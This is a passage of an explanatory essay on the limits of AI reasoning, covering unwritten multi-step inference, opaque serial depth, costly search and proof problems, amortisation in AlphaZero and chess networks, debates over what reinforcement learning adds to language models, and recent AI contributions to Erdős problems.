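In the newest measurements, *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with their reasoning mode switched off. They built questions from chains of up to six facts in Wikidata, an open database. For example, "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires two facts, who directed the film and when he was born. They tested a model's memory only on chains in which it knew each fact, and removed chains with obvious shortcuts.

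The paper's main figures are for versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, all large open models. When these models had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-fact questions but at most 12% of questions with four or more facts. Accuracy fell faster than it would if every additional fact reduced it by the same factor. In that case, a model that scored 64% with two facts would score about 26% with four.

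All three models did much better when the prompt contained the facts, even though the facts used invented names and appeared among 16 decoy chains. They correctly answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of the three-fact ones. Kimi's score fell to 81% with four facts, 58% with five and 29% with six. When the prompt gave the facts with the real names, so that the models could use both memory and the prompt, they correctly answered 36–71% of the six-fact questions.

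The difficulty of an inference depends on more than the number of facts. Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a random network of 50–60 points as a list of links. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. Each step in a chain of facts leads to one place, whereas a point in the network usually has several links to follow, and the model also has to exclude points it could reach directly.

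*Omanic* (2026) reports a similar gap on its own questions. Even when a model answered every component question correctly, it got only about 60% of the combined questions right without written steps.

Without writing out steps, these open models can combine about three facts if the facts are in the prompt. When they have to recall the facts from memory, they are unreliable with even two and usually fail with four. Such a model must therefore write out steps to reach many conclusions that a person would find easy. Detkov and colleagues did not test the leading closed models, which may do better.

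It is harder to say how quickly this boundary has moved, because the studies use different questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models pretrained for the study on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best models, transformers with 8 billion weights, were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The perfect scores of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron on two facts in the prompt suggest that larger models with more training do much better. Balesni and colleagues also saw signs that the gap between answers with and without written steps was narrowing in larger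 models, but their questions were about real people and works, so the models may have memorised more of the answers.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without intermediate steps that people can read. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this measure that depends on a model's design and not on how developers fine-tune or prompt it. In open models, this measure largely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. So recent models' progress on unwritten inference probably comes mostly from better use of a similar depth, while written reasoning has given them many more steps.

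A change in design could suddenly alter how much a model can infer without writing out steps. DiffusionGemma, a relative of Google's Gemma 4 models, refines a block of text over repeated passes instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates an upper bound on its opaque serial depth, which is the number of sequential steps a model could take without people being able to read them. The bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people cannot read what DiffusionGemma carries from one pass to the next, but only 1.1 times if they can. The larger figure does not show that training has taught the model to use those extra steps.

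## Answers that need search, proof or simulation

Writing out steps lets a model reason for longer than a single forward pass allows, but some questions take so many steps to answer that the amount of work becomes the main obstacle. Researchers have measured how much work it took to answer several such questions, all of them very short.

### Search: the factors of a 250-digit number

RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a public factoring challenge, is the product of two 125-digit primes. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) report in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* that finding the primes took about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is the work one processor core does in a year.

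Their method, the number field sieve, is an elaborate version of the shortcut for 1591, which equals 40² − 3². To factor N, it looks for two numbers X and Y such that N divides X² − Y², which equals (X − Y)(X + Y). Unless N divides X − Y or X + Y, the greatest common divisor of N and X − Y is one of the two primes.

To find X and Y, the program tests a vast number of candidates and keeps those for which two related integers both have only small prime factors. For RSA-250, it collected 8.7 billion of these candidates, including duplicates, which took 2,450 core-years. It spent the other 250 core-years on linear algebra with a matrix of about 405 million rows, to find which candidates combine to make squares.

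The same team factored a 240-digit number in about 953 core-years, so ten more digits nearly tripled the work. This fits the standard estimate for the method, which is that the number of steps grows roughly as

exp(1.923 (ln N)<sup>1/3</sup> (ln ln N)<sup>2/3</sup>).

Scaling up from RSA-250 with this formula gives more than 10<sup>14</sup> core-years for the 600-digit number in the first section. Boudot and colleagues warn that the formula is imprecise, so this figure is rough.

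### Proof: a colouring that does not exist

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three of them with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Their program for translating the problem into propositional logic has 19 lines, but there are 2<sup>7825</sup> possible colourings, or more than 10<sup>2355</sup>.

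They split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of selected numbers, then split each case again to get billions of smaller ones. A program showed that every case leads to a contradiction. The computation took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores. They had estimated that it would take 300,000 hours with the program's usual rules for choosing which numbers to fix.

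A suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second. There is no such simple evidence that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the proof in about 13,000 hours, and checking it then takes another 16,000. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the computation and checked the result with a formally verified program. Solving the cases took 508 processor days, and the final check took 2,608.

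The limit is 7,825 because every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives one colour to 5,180 and 5,865 and the other to 625 and 7,800. Since 5180² + 5865² and 625² + 7800² both equal 7825², neither colour is possible for 7,825. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but only the computation supports the claim about every valid colouring. Heule and colleagues leave open whether there is a proof short enough for people to read.

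### Simulation: a machine with ten instructions

A Turing machine with five internal states and two symbols, 0 and 1, needs at most ten instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. This description of one such machine has 34 characters:

`1RB1LC_1RC1RB_1RD0LE_1LA1LD_---0LA`

The first instruction, 1RB, means "write 1, move right and switch to state B". The dashes mean that the machine stops. Simulating the machine step by step from a tape of zeros shows that it stops after 47,176,870 steps. This is easy for a modern computer but would take a person more than a year at one step per second.

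There is also a shortcut. The machine works in rounds, and a single number x describes the tape at the start of each round. Its next value depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3:

| Form of x | Next value of x | Steps in the round |
|---|---|---|
| 3k | 5k + 6 | 5k² + 19k + 15 |
| 3k + 1 | 5k + 9 | 5k² + 25k + 27 |
| 3k + 2 | none, because the machine stops | 6k + 12 |

Starting from 0, x becomes 6, 16, 34 and so on up to 12,284, and the machine stops in the fifteenth round. The fifteen step counts add up to 47,176,870. A person could do these sums in an afternoon. A long simulation therefore does not prove that an answer needs a long computation, because there may be a pattern that nobody has found yet.

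It is much harder to show that no other five-state machine runs for longer before stopping. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves this by classifying 181,385,789 machines. Simulation can't settle the machines that never stop. One of them starts repeating only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, so the team needed proofs about whole families of machines and individual proofs for 13 more. They wrote the argument in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, which can check all of it in about 45 minutes on 13 cores. Finding the proof took an online collaboration two years and built on decades of earlier attempts.

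The six-state machine that holds the current record stops after more steps than any computer could simulate. Researchers know that it stops only because they found patterns in its behaviour. It is possible to build a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

| Question | Length of question | Work to find the answer | Work to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the factors of RSA-250? | 250 digits | About 2,700 core-years | One multiplication |
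| Is there a valid colouring up to 7,825? | 19-line program | About 35,000 processor hours | About 29,000 hours, including rebuilding the proof |
| When does the 34-character machine stop? | 34 characters | 47,176,870 steps, or 15 rounds with the shortcut | The same as finding it |
| Does any other five-state machine run longer before stopping? | One sentence | Two years of collaboration, after decades of attempts | About 10 core-hours |

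### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

A language model that can explain how a Turing machine works may still be unable to follow one for 47 million steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap by giving models both the plan and the facts they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total.

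If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p<sup>t</sup>. Its chance of success falls to s after about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. For s = 0.5, H is about 69 steps if p is 0.99, and about 693 if p is 0.999. A small improvement in reliability on each step can therefore greatly increase how long a task a model can finish.

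The models did worse than this formula suggests because their accuracy fell as they went on. With one word per turn and no written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors they included, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models stayed more accurate over long conversations, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Qwen3 models trained to think before answering did not have this problem, perhaps because they did not refer back to their earlier answers.

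Another test gave models all the words at once and measured how many they could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. To have an even chance of simulating the 34-character machine without a mistake, a model would need an error rate below one in about 68 million steps.

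These were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The task is also easier than simulating a machine in one respect, since a model can add numbers in any order but has to work out a machine's steps one after another. A model with access to a computer could avoid the problem by writing a short program. That would be enough for the 34-character machine, but no known program would help much with the 600-digit number.

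Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan, but planning can fail too. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested language-model agents on questions that they could answer by following links through a network of facts. Every network contained a route to the answer, but accuracy fell quickly as the route got longer. The paper attributes this mainly to bad early choices, which the agents made because they judged each step by how promising it looked at the time. A model that has all the facts may therefore still need to search for the right order to use them in.

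### Training a network on the results of search

A developer can also do a long computation in advance through amortisation, which means training a network to give in one pass an answer that earlier took a search. A well-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go from its rules alone and that DeepMind (2017) described as its own teacher.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes a program that combines a neural network with search. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated, which the network then evaluates. The simulations favour moves that have led to good positions,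 and moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

The search then gives each move a probability π<sub>a</sub>, which is higher the more simulations tried that move. These probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own. At the end of the game, the program knows the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

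(z − v)² − Σ π<sub>a</sub> log p<sub>a</sub>,

plus a small penalty for large weights. This brings v closer to the result and p closer to π. The next search then starts from a better network and usually finds still better moves, which become the next training targets.

Silver and colleagues compared several Go programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated highest. With a single pass per move, the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015, which scored 3,144 using search on 176 graphics processors. But adding search to the new network still raised its rating by more than 2,000 points, so amortisation had not made search unnecessary.

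Some kinds of answer seem harder than others for a network to learn to give without step-by-step computation. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero took so long to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can cross the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, perhaps because a person can follow one by repeating a simple step, whereas a network has to compute the outcome within a fixed number of layers.

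### Chess without search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to other games with AlphaZero. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, later compared AlphaZero and the similar program Leela Chess Zero with a chess transformer of their own. These are the ratings from their tournament, which are not comparable with the Go ratings:

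| Program | Network without further search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2,299 | Not applicable |
| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | Not applicable | 2,711 |

The transformer has 270 million weights and learned from 15.3 billion evaluations of moves by Stockfish, a leading chess program. Producing these evaluations would take one processor about 8,864 days. To choose a move, the transformer predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest chance. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only about 1.3% of the starting positions were in its training data. It can't have solved most of these by recall, so it must have learned patterns that apply to new positions.

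The chess network also reached a rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. But it remained about 400 points below Stockfish in the tournament and had trouble finishing games it was winning. It could judge individual positions well but could not follow a plan from one move to the next. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans without ever delivering checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

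Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap to Stockfish, but a better design would at least narrow it. They report that the Leela project's networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) play better than theirs at a similar size and with less computation.

A network that plays without a search program may still look ahead within its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied Leela's network on puzzles that are hard to judge without considering future moves. Altering the activations for squares that pieces would move to later in the best line of play had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. The study did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that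 it considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

The network does not always play the move that this look-ahead supports. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles for which the correct move appears inside the network but is lost before the output. It attributes the loss to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. In these cases the network has computed the answer in a single pass, and anyone who can read the right activations can recover it.

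### How much training replaces how much search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much computation during training can replace computation at inference time. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation allowed equally good play with about one-fifteenth of the computation per move, until the search was down to a single position.

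Jones had expected search to be much the cheaper of the two. He suggests that the exchange is possible because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves in all the positions it might meet. So the better choice depends on how often someone will use the network. Suppose that training costs T and search costs t per move. For n moves, the total cost is T + nt with the original training and 10T + nt/15 with ten times as much. The second is lower when

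nt > 9.6T.

The extra training therefore reduces total compute only if the original network would have used more than about ten times its training compute on search.

This exchange rate may not hold elsewhere. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that playing strength also increases predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones's work for the trade-off between training and search. Even in Hex, each additional row and column increased the training computation needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

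### What amortisation cannot do

Amortisation depends on the answers sharing patterns. Suppose a separate coin flip decides the yes-or-no answer to each 40-bit question. There are 2<sup>40</sup> questions, so a complete list of answers takes about 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and it has no pattern that could make it shorter. A network with 270 million weights of 32 bits each holds fewer than 10<sup>10</sup> bits. It could memorise some of the answers, but no amount of training would let it give all of them, and learning some would not help with the rest.

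Factoring is different because a short program determines every answer. Solved examples are also easy to make, since anyone can choose two primes and multiply them, whereas Ruoss and colleagues needed years of processor time to label their chess positions. But the examples help only if a network can learn a fast factoring method from them, and RSA encryption is secure only if no such method exists for ordinary computers. Finzi and colleagues' networks learned nothing from 48 steps of rule 30, although a few lines of code produced every answer.

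Training can still change which kind of answer a question has for a given model. The factors of RSA-250 are now in print, like those of the 129-digit number from 1977, so a model may have them as a stored answer, but this would not help it factor any other 250-digit number. A chess network trained on billions of evaluations can often find a good move in a position nobody has evaluated before, so for that network the move has become an inferable answer. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by asking a new question of the same kind.

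The number 47,176,870 is a less obvious case. Researchers had known since 1989 that a five-state machine stops after that many steps, and Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping, but the proof came only in 2024. A model trained in 2023 could therefore have correctly answered the question about the longest-running machine before anyone had done the computation needed to know the answer.

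## Whether reinforcement learning draws out old abilities or adds new ones

A chess network trained on the results of search can often judge a new position in a single pass. Reinforcement learning may do something similar for language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a computer scores the model's attempts, as it often can in mathematics and programming. Models improve a great deal this way, but researchers disagree about why. RLVR may give a model new abilities, or it may only increase how often the model uses abilities that the base model (the model before RLVR) already had from pretraining.

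### Many attempts at one problem

The dispute is mostly about a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To sample an answer, a computer picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer every time. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

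If a model answers correctly with probability p = 0.001 on each attempt, its chance of getting at least one right answer in k = 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 5% of its attempts. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

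### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On six sets of mathematics problems, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by RLVR. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

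These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after 450 steps of training:

| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, not used in training | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The pattern has small exceptions. One of the six training algorithms the team compared produced a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model's on all three sets. But on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

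A high pass@k can come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that seemed easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones left. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge.

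Even solutions that look valid can contain errors. The paper prints two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning, selected by hand from 2,048 samples. One counts how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model uses a valid formula, but it adds the numbers of owners to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the answer, 73, is right. The model's reasoning was much better than a random guess, but it reached the right answer partly by luck.

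Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find correct solutions more efficiently without giving it new ways to reason. As evidence, they report that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised pass@k at every k they tested, so pass@k can rise when a model learns something new.

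### Getting the same gain without training

If the base model already has the ability, a better sampling method might bring it out. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using power sampling. It raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results, so that likely answers become much more likely.

Raising the probabilities of complete answers to a power differs from making each next word more predictable. Suppose an answer starting with A has only one possible continuation, with a total probability of 0.4, and an answer starting with B has three, each with a total probability of 0.2. B is the more likely first word, at 0.6, and raising the first-word probabilities to the fourth power increases its share to 84%. Applying the same power to complete answers gives A 84% instead, because A leads to the single most likely answer.

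There are too many possible answers to list, so the program starts with a draft, repeatedly picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It keeps or rejects each new version by a rule that favours text to which the base model assigns high probability. This takes about nine times as many tokens as generating one answer normally.

On MATH500, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for RLVR. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it did slightly better than RLVR, which had been trained only on mathematics problems. These results are better evidence of existing ability than a high pass@k, because power sampling chose answers using only the base model's own probabilities, without a checker.

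Power sampling has not worked as well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, where RLVR raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, power sampling was no better overall than always choosing the most probable next token. It also left more answers unfinished, so the failure may come from the sampler rather than from a lack of ability in the base model.

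They had more success letting the base model write most of each answer and using the trained model's token only where the two models preferred different ones. These were about 4% of the tokens, but they recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, reduced accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned which word to use in a particular place.

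RLVR may add more than the 4% figure suggests. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices per answer, and each choice affects everything after it. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this shows reasoning unavailable to the base model, but it does show that a trained model's own pass@k can understate the value of what it learned.

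*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the internals of models and concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing the probabilities of outputs rather than how a model internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning.

### Teaching a model to combine what it knows

Tests on ordinary mathematics problems can't easily settle the dispute, because nobody knows exactly what the base model learned in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore invented a task using 25 functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of letters. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, and func_15 puts quotation marks around each letter. Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 to the result gives «a»«b».

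Researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B what each of a set of string functions does. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, hiding the definitions and rewarding only the correct final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared during reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three functions and from 1% to about 15% on combinations of four, although the model had never trained on combinations that long. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought almost no improvement on these problems. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the two-function problems did little better, reaching at most 2.6% on combinations of three.

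With five functions, the trained model's lead also grew with more attempts, from about 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. With one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues would expect. When a benchmark consists mostly of problems that the base model can already solve, its average can hide a new skill that matters only on the other problems. Yuan and colleagues call this the "reranking illusion".

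The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number problems rose from about 17% to 35% after training on string problems alone, but only in a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown.

Other controlled experiments have given conflicting results on how much a model must learn before reinforcement learning can extend its abilities. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model solve longer chains of calculations if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, similarly report that reinforcement learning maintains a model's ability to combine operations but doesn't deepen it.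 *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports the opposite, based on experiments in a small world of symbols where the researchers knew all the pretraining data. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that the base model rarely solved even with far more samples.

These results may be less contradictory than they look. The last paper also finds that new strategies emerge only if pretraining has organised the basic steps into procedures. Llama had probably seen many nested functions in computer code, so Yuan and colleagues' model may have started with the kind of example that *Select and Improve* had to supply. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills rarely helped with problems that combined them, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions. Reinforcement learning seems able to extend a way of combining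 steps, but only if the model has a starting point and is rewarded for combining them.

Large gains could also come from making each step more reliable, the explanation *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) favours. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten about 0.1% of the time (0.5<sup>10</sup>). If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model completes all ten 35% of the time. It has learned no new step, but it can now usually solve the problem within a few attempts.

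### Does longer training help?

In Yue and colleagues' experiment, pass@256 fell as training continued. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues that longer training can expand what a model can solve. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL found sustained gains on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike those in training, but no further progress on others. It attributes the conflicting findings to differences in the base model, the task and the length of training.

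Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how a model could gain abilities while its pass@256 falls. Training commonly uses eight attempts per problem. If one of them is correct, a reasonable estimate of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, and the model may then fail on other problems it could have solved before. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

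They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They also found that ordinary RLVR enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

But failing 256 times does not show that p is zero. If p is 0.002, a model has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If it then makes another 256 attempts without further training, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Some apparently new solutions will therefore be due to luck. The experiment that raised the overall score is more convincing, since luck should not favour the trained model.

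Very rare successes are also hard for RLVR to use. If each attempt at a problem has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is about 0.8%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that a problem with no correct attempt gives training no successful reasoning to reinforce. Much of the improvement on such problems must therefore come from practice on easier ones.

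### Who found the answer?

Suppose a base model has probability p = 0.001 of answering some problem correctly, and a computer checks 1,000 of its answers and finds one correct. Did the model know the answer?

Picking one candidate out of 1,000 takes log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about 10 bits of information, because each yes-or-no question can at best halve the list. In general, the checker supplies log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits when it filters the answers of a model that is right with probability p so that only correct ones remain. The model did not supply those 10 bits, because if it could have identified the right answer by itself, it could have given that answer more often. Until the check, nothing in the list of samples marks the correct answer, and a wrong one may well appear more often. The answer therefore came from a search in which the model generated candidates and the checker chose among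 them.

The opposing view is that even p = 0.001 can reflect considerable ability. Suppose a proof is 1,000 binary digits long and no other string of that length is a valid proof. Random typing would produce it with probability 2<sup>−1000</sup>. A model that writes it once in 1,000 attempts has supplied about 990 of the bits, leaving about 10 for the checker. It would be strange to credit the checker with the proof and say the model had no relevant ability.

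This objection is right about ability. The model's contribution is

log<sub>2</sub>(p / p<sub>0</sub>) bits,

where p<sub>0</sub> is the chance that a blind guess is correct. For the proof this is about 990 bits, but for an AIME problem with p = 0.001 it is zero, because blind guessing does equally well. So p by itself does not show how much a model can do. But even in the case of the proof, the model does not know that this string is the valid one. It knows how to write plausible proofs, and someone still has to find out which of them works. A mathematician with 1,000 ideas for a proof, one of them correct, is in much the same position before she tries them.

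### What "only elicits" can mean

Whether RLVR only elicits abilities therefore depends on what counts as having one. If any answer with a non-negligible p counts, much of the measured improvement on ordinary benchmarks is elicitation. But this definition needs a limit on the number of attempts, k. A language model normally gives every finite text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every proof. It would then count as able to prove every provable theorem, which is logical omniscience again. With a limit of about 1,000 attempts, the claim that RLVR only elicits abilities is testable, and the five-function problems are evidence against it.

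If an ability counts only when a model can use it in one attempt without a checker, RLVR clearly adds abilities. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to favour attempts that the checker accepts, and the trained model can then do better on new problems without a checker. This is amortisation, as in AlphaZero's training loop, even if the base model could have found every solution by repeated sampling. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that the same process can erase the rare correct solutions that repeated sampling is useful for finding.

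If a base model answers a question correctly with probability 0.001, an overseer with a checker can find the right answer by drawing enough samples. Without a checker, a thousand samples give her about 999 wrong answers and one right one, and she can't tell which is right. Taking the most common answer won't help unless the wrong ones are extremely varied. In the terms used for the crossword solver, these are different access conditions, and a high pass@k describes only the one with a checker. RLVR can make a single unchecked answer more reliable, but it needs a checker for the training problems, and how far the improvement extends to questions that nobody can check is a separate question.

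## Recent mathematical results by AI, and how much was already in the literature

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson described what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". His best-known example concerns Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Some papers reported that people with the disease tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. Others reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. The two sets of papers did not cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help these patients.

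The inference was inductive, so it needed testing. A small clinical trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped some patients tolerate cold, though not those whose symptoms came from another disease. The reasoning took only two steps, as in the question about the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. So an answer that nobody knows can still be inferable for a reader who has seen both sets of papers.

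When an AI system solves a problem that mathematicians considered open, it may have done a long computation or combined two published results that nobody had put together. Someone may also have already published the answer.

### Open problems with published solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom objected at once. According to an account on SoylentNews, he explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

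According to the timeline *AI and Math State of the Art*, GPT-5 found ten existing papers and produced no new proofs. The answers were all in the literature already, so its computation went into finding them. This was still useful, because relevant papers can be hard to find when they are scattered or use different terminology.

No number of unsuccessful searches can prove that a solution is new, because a single overlooked paper could show that it already existed. Confidence that a result is new therefore depends on how many experts have looked for earlier versions, and obscure problems have attracted few.

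### Three results from 2026

Erdős problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced a solution in about 80 minutes. That solution led to a proof that uses a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. The process starts at a large number and repeatedly divides the current number by one of its factors. Every number it reaches divides all the earlier ones, so it can land on at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of landing on each member therefore add up to at most 1, which limits how many members the set can have and how small they can be.

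Markov chains are a standard tool already in the literature, but their use on this problem seems to have been new. Terence Tao and Jared Lichtman, a number theorist who had proved a related conjecture, both saw a new idea in it. The 80-minute figure covers one successful run and excludes any failed attempts on this problem or others.

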